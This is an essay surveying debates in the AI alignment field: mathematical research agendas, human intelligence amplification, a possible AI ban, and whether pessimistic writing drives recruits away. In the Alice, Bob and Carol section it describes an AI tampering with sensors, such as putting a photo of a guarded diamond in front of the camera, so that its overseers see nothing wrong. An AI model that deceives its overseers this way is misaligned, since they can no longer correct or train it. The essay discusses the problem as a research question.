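Another participant objected to the mathematical problems themselves. Many of them involve proving things about computer programs in general, which is usually hopeless because programs are so varied. Others are not yet well defined. For instance, a theory of rational decisions may need to say what would follow if some mathematical truth were false, such as if 7 were not a prime number. No such situation exists, so someone has to do the philosophical work of deciding what properties it should have before anyone can prove anything about it. A working mathematician who had tried some of these problems agreed. The objector still thought progress was possible if someone could make the problems tractable while keeping them relevant to AI.

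### The mathematical programmes on offer

Participants who wanted mathematicians to work on alignment could name several places to start:

- Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell who gave a talk called *Math for AI Safety* in 2024, had just opened a public repository of problems under the same name. Levine explained that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of them, organised into eight research agendas, while he was writing a survey paper.
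- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, studies "heuristic arguments", a way to reason about what a neural network will do without a full proof. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* was sceptical of this approach because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment.
- The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, supports work on the mathematical foundations of safe AI. The reading list in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* includes work on verifying neural networks and on building models of the world out of smaller parts.
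- Vanessa Kosoy's programme uses learning theory, the mathematics of how a system generalises from examples, to build a theory of agents. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why this branch of mathematics matters. A model can do well in training and then act unsafely when its circumstances change, and a good theory might predict when.
- Resolution, a new organisation, was also looking into learning theory. A mathematician who was leaving a postdoctoral job for AI safety reported that its learning theory team had stopped taking applications because too many people had applied.

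Resolution's difficulty suggests that some of these programmes need experienced people to select and supervise recruits more than they need more recruits. In the short run, the field loses nothing if a mathematician is steered away from a team that can't read the application.

So lists of problems do exist. In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (2025) was collecting another for a conference on alignment theory, with contributions from ARC. TsviBT's complaint must be that such lists leave out the problems that matter. Levine's repository doesn't settle this, because an AI that can write a plausible mathematical problem may be unable to judge whether solving it would make anyone safer.

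AI has also changed what mathematicians can contribute. If AI can prove hard theorems, human recruits are least needed on clearly stated problems. In *AI safety for mathematicians*, alkjash argues that people can now contribute mainly "research taste", the ability to choose good questions and good ways to formalise them, and that nobody has better taste than mathematicians. TsviBT says the field lacks something close to this, but the two disagree about whether a newcomer can learn it in a reasonable time.

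alkjash thinks that parts of the field are as beautiful as pure mathematics. One example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. This looks circular, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that two such programs will find the proof and cooperate. The theorem might one day help people understand how large groups of AI agents behave, though it does not show how to give any of them good goals.

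### Working for a halt

Another participant thought the current researchers did not seem capable of making progress, and suggested that mathematicians work out how to stop anyone from building superintelligence soon. Some of this work is technical, and alkjash mentions the problem of monitoring AI chips to make sure nobody uses them to train new models. Others suggested ordinary politics, such as promising to vote against AI data centres and persuading one more person to do the same.

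Campaigning for a ban will not appeal to every mathematician. Baker (2026) writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that the world is not going back to the time before language models, and wants mathematicians to decide what they must protect and how to adapt. A participant in the July discussion expected self-improving AI whatever treaties governments signed, because at least the US National Security Agency would build it. The participant concluded that mathematicians were needed for a theory of mind. Someone who holds that view would consider campaigning for a ban a waste of talent.

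Once a ban is in force, there is less campaigning to do. A mathematician who had joined the movement might help with verification, but would otherwise face the same choice between alignment and amplification.

### What amplification would involve

Yudkowsky and Soares want to make people smarter partly because they do not trust AI to solve alignment, whereas a more intelligent person would at least start with a human mind. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable enough to solve alignment would be dangerous, as MIRI's treaty drafters also argue, and adds that nobody could check whether its proposals were safe.

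The goal in TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is to have many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of 205, although no test can measure IQ that high. Only about one person in a trillion would reach this level naturally, so probably nobody alive has. The table shows the main methods and the obstacles TsviBT describes.

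| Method | What it would involve | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering | Having a child from a cell that contains many gene variants associated with high IQ | Nobody fully understands how to give the cell the chemical markings it needs for healthy development, and the child has to grow up |
| Gene editing in adults | Changing such variants in living brain cells | It is hard to reach enough cells, editing can damage DNA, and the gain is probably at most two or three standard deviations |
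| Brain implants | Adding electronic connections within one brain or between two | A major effect within one brain would probably take over a million connections, current implants provide under 10,000, and electrodes kill neurons |
| Neuron transplants | Growing more than 100 million neurons and putting them into a brain | The surgery is risky, and the new cells may not integrate properly |
| Brain emulation | Simulating a scanned brain on a computer, then improving the software | Scientists know little about the slower processes in neurons, and partial success could itself be a dangerous advance in AI |

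TsviBT expects germline engineering to work. The calculation starts from a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many gene variants. Existing scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ, which is the square root of that share, is slightly over one third. If scientists could produce a cell whose score was ten standard deviations above average, the child's expected IQ would be at least 3.3 standard deviations above average, or about 50 points.

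This is less than half the goal of seven. To reach seven without raising the score further, scientists would need one that explained 49% of the variation. The estimate also assumes the effects keep adding up in combinations no human has ever had. These scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well than between strangers, so the real gain could be smaller. Parents well above average would give the child a head start. But even if every step worked, the first children might be brilliant without being the unprecedented geniuses TsviBT thinks alignment requires.

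### How long a ban would have to last

A commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 post in favour of amplification, noted that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. If dangerous AI arrives within 15 years, these children will still be at school. *FAQ*, which also defends amplification, concedes part of this objection.

Advocates reply that there may be more time than that. In 2023, TsviBT's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* urged people to prepare for worlds in which AGI is 20 or 50 years away, as well as those in which it comes sooner. Another reply, in the discussion of TsviBT's *HIA and X-risk part 2*, is that implants or drugs that act on the brain could in theory work much faster, because adults could use them. But new medical treatments often take ten years or more to develop and test, and the methods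 for adults offer smaller or more doubtful gains.

A long ban would largely solve the problem of time. If germline engineering is ready in five years, the first children are born a year later, and they begin research at 20 to 25, they would start 26 to 31 years into the ban. If alignment takes 25 serial years, as in Soares's toy model, and they work twice as fast as other people, they would finish roughly 40 years into the ban. Greenblatt's Plan A allows ten years for safety work, and the oldest of these children would be four when that period ended.

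A 40-year ban with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 33% chance of collapsing before they finish. In this example the technology is only five years away, so extra research could save at most five years, which would cut the risk to 30%. Most of the delay is childhood, which talent and money can't shorten.

Ordinary researchers who worked throughout the same ban would finish the 25 serial years some 15 years before the enhanced ones, if they were capable of the work. So amplification is a reason to abandon alignment research only if ordinary people cannot do the work in any realistic time. TsviBT thinks they probably can't, because the philosophical problems are probably too hard for the present population to solve in the few decades available. Someone less certain would want both amplification and alignment research, though the two would compete for some of the same people. TsviBT appeals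 to anyone young and clever as well as to experts in fields such as stem cells and brain implants, and in the July discussion asked to hear from mathematicians who might want to help.

Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. TsviBT (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, answers that making AI safe takes more understanding than making it dangerous, so extra intelligence should help safety more. TsviBT also expects more intelligent researchers to see the danger more easily and refuse to build it. The July discussion seems to count against that second claim, because it began with the example of some of the cleverest people in the world joining OpenAI without having thought about the danger. TsviBT accepts that very smart people can deceive themselves. A ban would reduce the risk, though a secret laboratory would still be eager to hire such people.

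### Warning people off to slow AI down

Some people go further and see deterrence as useful in itself. In another online discussion, one commenter argued that the fewer new people learn technical AI skills, the better. Only a few dozen or a few hundred researchers will contribute much to building very powerful AI, but nobody can identify them in advance, so companies have to train and employ many thousands. Each talented young person who chooses another subject makes it a little harder for companies to find those few.

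The commenter included most alignment researchers in this, because companies can use their results. The physicist Michael Nielsen similarly worries that much alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities despite good intentions. The commenter accepted that people must be able to understand a reliable alignment plan if one ever appears, but thought enough people already could. The commenter also thought delay was good in itself, since ten more years of human life would be worth having even if AI then killed everyone.

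The person the commenter was replying to thought this argument considered only one of many relationships. People also move from general AI work into safety, and progress in safety attracts more of them. A warning that keeps someone out of AI altogether removes a possible safety researcher as well as a possible capabilities researcher.

Warnings also work best on people who take the danger seriously. A company that loses such an applicant can usually hire someone who doesn't take it seriously, and it can use AI to do some of the work. Deterrence could therefore reduce the companies' talent slightly while considerably reducing the number of people there who are willing to object. Its effect on mathematicians who have already lost faith in their own subject depends largely on what they would do instead. Persuading one to retrain in genetics may help, but one who hears only that alignment is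 hopeless may take a job at OpenAI.

An enforced ban removes most of the reason to steer gifted people away from alignment research, because there is no longer a legal race to slow down. Keeping trained people away from secret programmes would still make sense, but paying them to do alignment research would be one way to do that.

Richard Hollerith, who supports a ban, wants the AI laboratories shut until someone has a good plan for controlling or aligning AI. He expects finding one to take at least three or four decades, because people have searched full-time for more than two decades and report that it is very difficult. His position gives gifted people a reason to avoid the laboratories, but it would make little sense for none of them to look for such a plan.

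### Whether anyone can know in advance

Two decades of poor results are weaker evidence than they seem. The field was tiny until recently, and conceptual progress is uneven. Anyone who thinks one unexpected discovery could bring superintelligence much closer should accept that another could do the same for alignment. The question about nonsofic groups stayed open for 27 years, and then an AI answered it. But mathematicians knew what an answer would look like, and alignment researchers don't know that about their hardest problems, so the comparison is a better reason to hope for a breakthrough in alignment than to expect one.

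A field that turns gifted people away can't find out whether it was wrong to do so, because the lack of successes among people who never tried isn't evidence of what they could have done. TsviBT does not want to forbid anyone from trying, but advises people to know what they would give up, keep a way out, and feel free to decide against it. TsviBT considers deciding against it much healthier than taking a nearby job and pretending that it addresses the hard problems. alkjash suggests reading groups and fellowships lasting a few months, so that a mathematician could learn a good deal without giving up a career.

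Suppose each of 100 gifted recruits has an independent 1% chance of finding an essential idea during a long ban. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If each recruit's chance is instead one in 10,000, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 1%, and most of them would probably do more good elsewhere. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and researchers can learn very little about it unless some recruits try.

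## The case that pessimistic writing drives gifted researchers away

Most people who write pessimistically about alignment research want it to succeed, and many want more gifted people to work on it. Their critics say the writing drives such people away. A talented student reads that the field is failing, decides that joining would be pointless, and goes into finance or genetics instead.

A pessimistic text could cost the field a recruit in several ways:

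- The reader concludes that the problem is hopeless, so nothing they did would matter.
- The reader expects people in the field to scorn a newcomer's work.
- The reader dislikes the tone and stops before reaching the arguments.
- The reader joins, works under a constant sense of doom, and burns out.

All of these might affect gifted people more because they have better alternatives. Suppose someone values solving alignment at 1,000 units and their best other career at 10. They should join if they think their chance of making the difference is above 1%. For a more gifted person whose other career is worth 50, the threshold is 5%. If a gloomy essay lowers both people's estimate from 6% to 3%, only the more gifted one stays away.

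But a more gifted person probably also has a better chance of making the difference. If talent multiplies that chance by five as well, the essay affects both people equally. The argument works only if talent improves people's other prospects more than their prospects in alignment. This is plausible for people like the mathematicians of July 2026. They have shown that they can solve well-stated problems, but that may be a poor guide to success in a field where researchers have trouble stating the problems.

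Gifted people are also used to respect and can easily find it elsewhere. Those too busy to study an unfamiliar field's arguments may judge it by how its members behave. If the work makes them miserable, they can quickly get another job.

### Concluding that the problem is hopeless

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an online conversation published in November 2021, an anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky how he felt about the recent growth of the safety community. He replied "Very grim", because he expected AI capabilities to get so far ahead of alignment that everybody would die soon after the first powerful systems arrived. He thought more money wouldn't obviously help, because it would just pay for more low-quality work. A potential recruit could easily take this personally, since much of that money would go to hiring recruits.

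Yudkowsky went further on 1 April 2022, when he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". The strategy was a joke, but the forecast was serious. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He said it was hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", so he suggested that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

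He defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so that doubling the odds earns one point. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about the same score, because it also roughly doubles the odds, but it adds only 0.1 percentage points instead of 17. This measure gives people who already expect to fail a reason to value small contributions. It gives little such reason to a reader comparing careers by how much good each would do, because that depends on the gain in percentage points.

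Yudkowsky was not telling people to give up. In the same post, he regretted that the world lets thousands of brilliant young people go into theoretical physics when they could be working on the real difficulties of alignment. His critics thought he was driving these same people away.

The post drew more than 500 comments. One commenter rejected it with an expletive, saying that aiming for dignity felt like giving up and that nobody would fight as hard for it as for a future worth having. Another could not see how the post would make anyone happier or more productive. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximize the log odds of survival, but still called the framing "demotivating and depressing". (In card games, a losing player's outs are the few cards that could still win.) One of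 Yudkowsky's colleagues replied that people differ, and recommended trying several attitudes and keeping whichever one worked.

The best defence of the forecast is that it may be true. If it is, a gifted person who reads it and chooses another career has made a well-informed decision, and recruiters who hid it would have tricked that person into a bad one. Alarm also attracts people to the field, since anyone who thinks the experts have the problem under control has little reason to join them. Some readers of "Death With Dignity" said it persuaded them to work on alignment.

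Even if the forecast is true and humanity will probably fail, readers can wrongly conclude that one more able person would make no difference. One person might make an unusually large difference in a tiny field with few ideas.

### What slow progress proves

Much of the pessimism comes from how little the field has achieved, but an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that this is unsurprising. It put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety at about 150, up from about five a decade earlier. If that number grew at a constant percentage rate, these researchers had put in about 430 person-years. By the rough estimates given earlier, P versus NP has taken around ten times as much work and is still unsolved, yet few people conclude that it will never be solved.

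The essay also mentions that Wilbur Wright once thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later helped build the first aeroplane that flew. Yudkowsky had used the same story to argue that dangerous AI could arrive without much warning. The essay uses it to argue that if researchers can't tell a discovery that is decades away from one that is a year away, their feeling of being stuck is weak evidence that alignment is far off. This is a good argument against confident despair, but researchers would also feel stuck if the problem were impossible.

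The essay concluded that the field probably needs tens of thousands of researchers for several decades. A critic in the comments doubted that numbers would help, because a company assigns its best people to a hard technical problem, not 10,000 people. The critic had interviewed leading alignment researchers who said newcomers with little background were making it harder to think. When someone pointed to the many new research groups, the critic said nearly all were pursuing ideas at least five years old.

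If the critic is right, which people gloomy writing deters matters more than how many. Losing one person with a new idea could harm the field more than losing a hundred average recruits, which might do little harm and would save the field's best people some time.

### Expecting scorn

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky praised a few people. He said Paul Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that hardly anyone else was trying to have such ideas, and that with ten more people like Christiano "something might go right". He thought Chris Olah's interpretability research could lead to something important, but far too late. He also credited Stuart Armstrong and several people who had worked at MIRI with useful results. Beyond these he saw "a vast desert" of work that was "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He thought this was because people choose projects they know will succeed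 and produce a paper, which he said rules out real research from the start.

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi replied with a long comment, introduced as a rant. Shimi thought that newcomers who looked first to the field's founder would conclude that nobody was doing anything valuable. Others would decide that they needed a lot of advanced mathematics to contribute. Shimi had mentored three such people, all capable of good thinking about alignment, and had struggled to convince them that they could manage without it. Shimi also said that MIRI's attitude had put off outsiders for years, especially machine learning researchers, and that anyone raising alignment with them first had to make clear that they didn't share MIRI's contempt for experiments.

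Shimi also complained that a verdict on the whole field helps nobody in it. If Yudkowsky could see why an approach would fail, Shimi argued, the people working on it needed to hear the reason.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Shimi had missed Yudkowsky's main point, which was that all the work so far, including MIRI's, fell far short of what was needed. Bensinger considered Yudkowsky's ranking of individual projects a side issue. MIRI employed one of the researchers whose work Shimi had called promising and helped to pay another. Another participant compared Yudkowsky to someone who wants to cure ageing and keeps meeting people who say they agree and then propose treatments for cancer. That person can think the treatments are real and still say that they won't stop anyone from dying of old age.

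Shimi later apologized at length, after some persuasion from Richard Ngo. Shimi had taken "fake" to mean that researchers were knowingly pretending, but now thought Yudkowsky meant only that they were not trying hard enough to actually solve the problem. Shimi also regretted making it more unpleasant for MIRI to share its views, but still worried that casual observers would accept the pessimism because of who expressed it, without examining the arguments. Another commenter was sorry to see the apology and called it "an unhealthy obeisance", saying that Yudkowsky's writing often seemed designed to exploit readers' doubts about their own intelligence.

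The apology settles what Yudkowsky meant, but it doesn't help his case on recruitment. If someone working in the field could mistake the passage for an accusation of bad faith, so could a student reading it for the first time.

A similar argument followed Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment had privately written a list of disagreements with it. One item disputed the idea, which the student attributed to Yudkowsky, that people are unlikely to make progress on alignment unless they discovered the problem for themselves. The student called this insane and could think of no other field like it; nobody expects climate researchers, for example, to have discovered global warming on their own.

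If TsviBT is right that nobody can yet state the important problems, then noticing one unprompted is a good sign in a researcher. But requiring researchers to have done so would be a stricter test every year, because fewer people can discover the danger unaided as it becomes better known. It would also make most field-building futile, since recruiting people means telling them about the problem.

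Yudkowsky asked why the student had kept the list private, and said people who disagreed or thought they had solutions should speak up. The student gave several reasons, including the effort of writing a proper post, anger at Yudkowsky's list, and fear of looking like a self-important newcomer. Another commenter told Yudkowsky that, whatever he intended, most people would learn from his posts to keep quiet. Yudkowsky suspected that they were also afraid of how others would react.

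One researcher in the discussion coped by treating Yudkowsky as a source of claims, checking each one, and not caring about looking like a fool to him. This is good advice for anyone who can follow it, but a field that depends on it will select people for thick skin, which has no obvious connection with research ability.

Bluntness does have one advantage for newcomers, which is that praise from a blunt person is easier to believe. A commenter with no reputation wanted Yudkowsky to be the first to judge a plan for reducing the danger, because Yudkowsky made so little effort to seem professional or impressive. A gifted recruit who has heard only compliments since childhood might find honest criticism attractive, if it came with reasons.

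### Disliking the tone

Some readers dismiss pessimistic writing before they consider its reasons. One commenter on "Death With Dignity" said their brother dismissed the whole subject because Yudkowsky struck him as an alarmist with a cult-like following. Others answered that far fewer people would believe in the danger without Yudkowsky. Both may be right, since the same style can persuade some readers and repel others. The effect on recruitment depends on which group includes more of the people alignment needs. Established scientists seem likely to be among those repelled, because they have reputations to protect.

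Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is about as critical of the field's work as anything by Yudkowsky, but it is written in a different spirit. Aschenbrenner, who went on to work on alignment at OpenAI, counted roughly 300 alignment researchers against at least 100,000 people in machine learning. Only about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its team for aligning superhuman systems. He compared interpretability research to doing particle physics to make a nuclear reactor safe two hours before someone switches it on. The leading companies hoped to use somewhat aligned AIs to help align smarter ones, and he found it embarrassing that nobody had a better plan.

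Yet Aschenbrenner thought alignment was solvable. He argued that the effort put into it so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the failure to solve it was very weak evidence about whether anyone could. He expected experiments to become more useful as models improved. He wanted the world's best machine learning researchers to join billion-dollar projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. A gifted reader would learn from the essay that the existing work was poor and that this was a reason to join the field and improve on it.

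One commenter thanked Aschenbrenner for making clear that he did not consider OpenAI evil, and for explaining what he thought was wrong with each approach. The commenter contrasted this with prominent figures who had simply called nearly everybody in the field insane. Shimi had wanted the same kind of explanation from Yudkowsky two years earlier. Both readers could accept a harsh judgement but wanted reasons that a researcher could use.

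Another commenter agreed with about 80% of the essay but saw no good argument that alignment was solvable. They thought that believing so was dangerous because it encouraged companies to press ahead and reassured governments that clever people were dealing with the problem. They wanted more pessimism about alignment and more optimism about stopping AI development. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants a ban, because an essay that attracts researchers by presenting the problem as solvable may also persuade politicians that they can leave it to the researchers.

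Readers can also learn from a book they find depressing. According to *more reactions to if anyone builds it everyone dies*, Peter Wildeford, who is very optimistic about what people could do with advanced AI, called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depressing but also "a much-needed missing piece". However, Wildeford already took the danger seriously, so we can infer little from his reaction about how a newcomer would respond.

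### Joining and burning out

In November 2022 a student who was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment published *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*. The student had noticed a habit of treating research ability as fixed. People heard that they should stay in alignment only if their ability was above some cut-off. The student thought that even a year of work was too short to judge anyone, since people improve, and guessed that part of the field's burnout came from constant hints that you might not be good enough and could never become so.

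A commenter described people who are trapped by two beliefs. They believe that the world will end unless someone prevents it, so a day off feels like a betrayal, but they also believe that they aren't good enough to prevent it. The second belief keeps them from working hard and feeling useful, and the first keeps them from leaving with a clear conscience.

In 2015, a senior member of the community told another commenter that they were probably not clever enough for alignment. The commenter had by then been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for nearly seven months. Other senior people encouraged the commenter, who stayed. Two years later, the member who had discouraged them admitted to having been wrong. Without the others' encouragement, the commenter would probably have left, and nobody would have discovered the mistake.

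One reply came from someone who had tried and failed to become an alignment researcher, and was now much happier in a relaxed, well-paid machine learning job. This person wished the field's guides had told people below the cut-off not to bother. Encouragement can also hurt people, and blunt warnings might have spared this person a great deal of misery.

Others defended selection in general. Medicine rejects applicants at every stage because bad doctors do harm, and bad alignment research can also do harm. Most alignment research happens outside institutions that could reject anyone, so people have to judge their own suitability. One commenter added that if an exceptional person is worth a thousand times as much as a good one, a field should look for exceptional people instead of trying to train ordinary ones.

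The commenter's argument is a reason to select carefully, but it is also a reason not to tell people to give up. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 people interested in alignment could do important work, and that senior researchers judge each person correctly 80% of the time. If they discourage everyone they think unsuitable, they spare 792 people a disappointing career but turn away two of the ten who could do important work. The more valuable such people are, the greater the loss.

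Selection makes more sense for places with a mentor, because these are scarce. In the same example, choosing only from people judged suitable raises the share who are exceptional from 1% to about 4%. A mentor can choose this way without telling everyone else to leave the field. Several commenters preferred short trials, in which people try some research and move on quickly if it goes badly. A trial gives better evidence than a first impression and makes failure less of a personal disaster.

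### The trade-off before and during a ban

Some groups, notably MIRI, now also use pessimistic writing to campaign for a ban. If such writing wins support for a ban but deters recruits, anyone judging it has to weigh the added support against the lost recruits.

In the earlier formula for the danger, (1 − p) × (1 − s), p is the probability of a lasting ban and s is the probability of safety without one. Suppose a bleak book raises p by five percentage points and lowers s by five. If p starts at 50% and s at 10%, the danger falls from 45% to about 43%. If p starts at 10% and s at 50%, the danger rises from 45% to about 47%. So two people who agree on the book's effects could still disagree about whether to publish it, because one has more faith in treaties and the other in research.

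A ban would weaken the case for despair, because Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast compared the speed of alignment research with the speed of AI progress, which a ban would slow or stop. Researchers could take a holiday without fearing that the lost time might end the world. But if most alignment work is fake or predictable, extra decades would mostly produce more of it unless people with better ideas joined. Scorn that kept those people away would do more damage than it does now, because they would have had time to finish their work.

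## The case for candour about the field's failures

Keeping quiet about bad research also does harm. Newcomers copy it, funders pay for more of it, and a gifted person who could have done better may never learn that better work was needed. In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem although the field was still growing. It criticises existing research very harshly, and Wentworth wrote it partly to attract the people he thought the field was missing.

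### Looking where the light is

Wentworth opens with an old joke about a policeman who finds a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight. The policeman asks whether he lost them there, and the man says he lost them in the park but is looking under the streetlight because the light is better.

Wentworth had been fairly hopeful about AI because he expected alignment researchers to settle on a shared approach and then progress much faster. By late 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead". He thought most people in AI safety were working on easy problems, and few on the ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

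He does not defend this claim. Answering every researcher's reasons for their own project would take hundreds of pages, so he links to older arguments and asks people to object there. He also apologizes for speculating about what researchers are thinking, and admits that he is treating them like children who should be quiet while the grown-ups talk. The essay explains how a field could go wrong, but offers little to persuade readers who doubt that this one has.

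### Alice, Bob and Carol

Most of the explanation is a story about two imaginary newcomers:

1. Alice and Bob finish computer science degrees at a middling university, and each gets a short grant or a place on a training programme.
2. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. Bob works on debate between AI systems.
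3. After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical work on AI governance.
4. Bob has some small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

Anyone can see that Bob has results, but nobody can easily measure how much they help humanity survive. The field therefore fills up, unintentionally, with people like Bob.

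This effect could be strong. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people start on hard problems each year and 100 on easy ones, and that 80% of the people on hard problems leave each year, but only 20% of those on easy ones. The field settles at 125 people on hard problems and 500 on easy ones, counted just after the new intake. Among those who have lasted exactly five years, people on easy problems outnumber those on hard ones by about 1,000 to one. These experienced people will train the newcomers and advise the funders.

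The numbers would be the same if the easy problems were also the important ones, and Wentworth acknowledges that they might be. So the model is a good reason not to infer that a topic matters from how many people work on it, but it gives us no reason to think that popular topics don't matter.

Wentworth thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive, Sam, who wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence but also needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two experts, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's view rules out racing, while Paul's might permit it if interpreted loosely. Sam adopts Paul's view, but the version that spreads through the company is more favourable to racing than Paul's own.

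A third newcomer, Carol, shows what Wentworth thinks happens inside a researcher's head. She is working on the same problem as Alice when she notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. An AI guarding a diamond, for example, could put a photograph of it in front of the camera. People would then see nothing wrong, so they could not correct the AI or train it to do better. Carol wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. She sees no way to begin, flinches, and returns to something easier. Wentworth lists the excuses she might then use:

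- She assumes the difficulty away and says the problem would be impossible otherwise.
- She says the easier version is useful progress at the margin.
- She says her work is for near-term AIs, which will solve the harder problems themselves.
- Most often, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her act as if her work is useful.

But excuses like these can also be good reasons. Scientists often simplify a problem to start on it, and using near-term AIs to align later ones is a serious plan at the leading companies. Wentworth says that people who are flinching can always find another rationalization. If so, nothing researchers say in defence of their projects can count as evidence against his theory.

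A capabilities ban would weaken Carol's third excuse, since nobody could build the better AIs that were supposed to do the hard part, though she could still hope that existing ones were good enough. The ban would also give Alice more than a few months. But unless funders supported people through years without results, the field would keep losing people like Alice however long the ban lasted.

### An insult and an invitation

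Wentworth proposes recruiting people who would succeed where Alice failed. He expects them not to flinch, because they would see something to try. In his experience, physicists who grasp the hard parts of alignment often immediately see a way to approach them. He cites the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as an example.

Wentworth blames the field's weakness mainly on how it recruits. Its main source of newcomers has been university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He says these clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering students, who aren't skilled enough to make progress on the hardest problems. He wants people at roughly the level of a "physics postdoc". He doesn't mind whether they hold a doctorate, and has only an undergraduate degree himself, but he thinks doctorates in nearly all other technical subjects,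 including machine learning, give people less general technical skill. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would also like the physicists to form a mostly separate community, so that they don't pick up the existing field's habits.

The evidence for this is thin, because people at a conference on alignment theory have already stayed with theory. Anyone who got nowhere would probably have left, as Alice did. Bob also felt that he was making progress, so a physicist who sees a way into the problem may be right, or may be mistaken as Bob was, despite being better at mathematics.

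The essay is therefore discouraging to some readers and a recruiting pitch to others. A student in one of those clubs learns that they need years of study before they can contribute anything useful. Adam Shimi had struggled to persuade capable newcomers that they could manage without advanced mathematics, and Wentworth's essay would have made that harder. A physicist learns that the most important problems are still open, that few people are working on them, and that physics is the right preparation.

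If Wentworth is right about who can do the work, candour benefits the field, which loses some Bobs and gains some physicists. If he is wrong, candour drives away useful people and insults those who stay. Even the physicist might wonder how the field would treat someone whose first idea failed.

### The dispute among theorists

One of the sharpest objections came from Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organize the ILIAD conference and whose work Wentworth had praised. He was flattered, but he did not want the conference to become part of a "culture war" within alignment. He thinks mathematical research on alignment is neglected and perhaps crucial, and he shares some of Wentworth's worries. But he called blanket dismissals silly and considered Wentworth's unfair and uninformed.

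Oldenziel defended several kinds of work that theorists tend to look down on. He was excited by sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts a person may be able to recognize, and he thought research on debate was vitally important. He said frightening demonstrations of AI misbehaviour may be poor science but probably influence policy more than a long conceptual essay. He also admitted that theory might come too late or never produce results, and that experimental methods might succeed instead.

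His practical worry was that the essay would needlessly antagonize people and make it even harder to win support for theoretical research. He quoted Adam Shai, another researcher who disagrees with much of the mainstream. Shai thinks dissenters have to show that the mainstream is wrong or do better. Turning an idea into an experiment persuades other people and stops researchers from fooling themselves with beautiful philosophy. Shai warned dissenters not to settle into the permanent role of the outsider who says interesting things but makes no real progress.

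One person who replied agreed that experimental research was valuable but thought another theorist would add much more than another experimenter, because so few people do theory. They wrote that antagonizing people is bad but "there's also value in speaking harsh truths", and thought Wentworth could have softened the essay's tone without losing much of its substance. Someone else disagreed, saying it would have been unreasonable to ask him to be much less antagonistic.

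A more frustrated reply concerned "defeaters", the participants' term for problems that will make any plan for aligning a powerful AI fail unless the plan deals with them. The critic had explained several defeaters to tens or hundreds of newcomers, apparently none of whom had gone on to avoid them, and asked what someone in that position should do.

When another participant asked the critic to be more direct, the critic argued that interpretability and neuroscience make the error of describing minds at the wrong level, much as someone who wants to understand arithmetic won't get far by studying the transistors in a calculator. The critic said researchers need to describe an AI in terms of the distinctions its own mind makes, and that most of them hardly try. A third person objected that a clever AI might exploit lower-level details that people had failed to understand. The critic answered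 that people could never block every such route, so they need to understand minds well enough to build one that doesn't want to use them.

Both arguments are good, and a newcomer could learn from either. But later in the discussion, someone said that researchers in these fields understood the difficulty very well, and the critic replied, "I don't believe you." The critic may be right that most of them don't, but a newcomer can't learn anything from that reply.

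### Fear of criticizing powerful people

Richard Ngo attributes the field's failures less to what people find easy, as Wentworth does, than to what they are afraid to say. In *What just happened?*, where he traces how alignment researchers came to build RLHF, he argues that "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" kept the field from noticing what was going wrong. Its members also tried hard to be charitable and tended to treat disagreements as honest mistakes, so they rarely established in public who was reasoning badly because it suited them, or who was lying.

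Ngo includes himself in his criticism of the field. In 2026 he reread a post Adam Shimi had written years earlier, which touched on the field's reluctance to criticize AI companies, and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He also remembers Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in AI methods would be safer, because it would leave fewer unused chips for a sudden jump later. Ngo believed Altman was sincere until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

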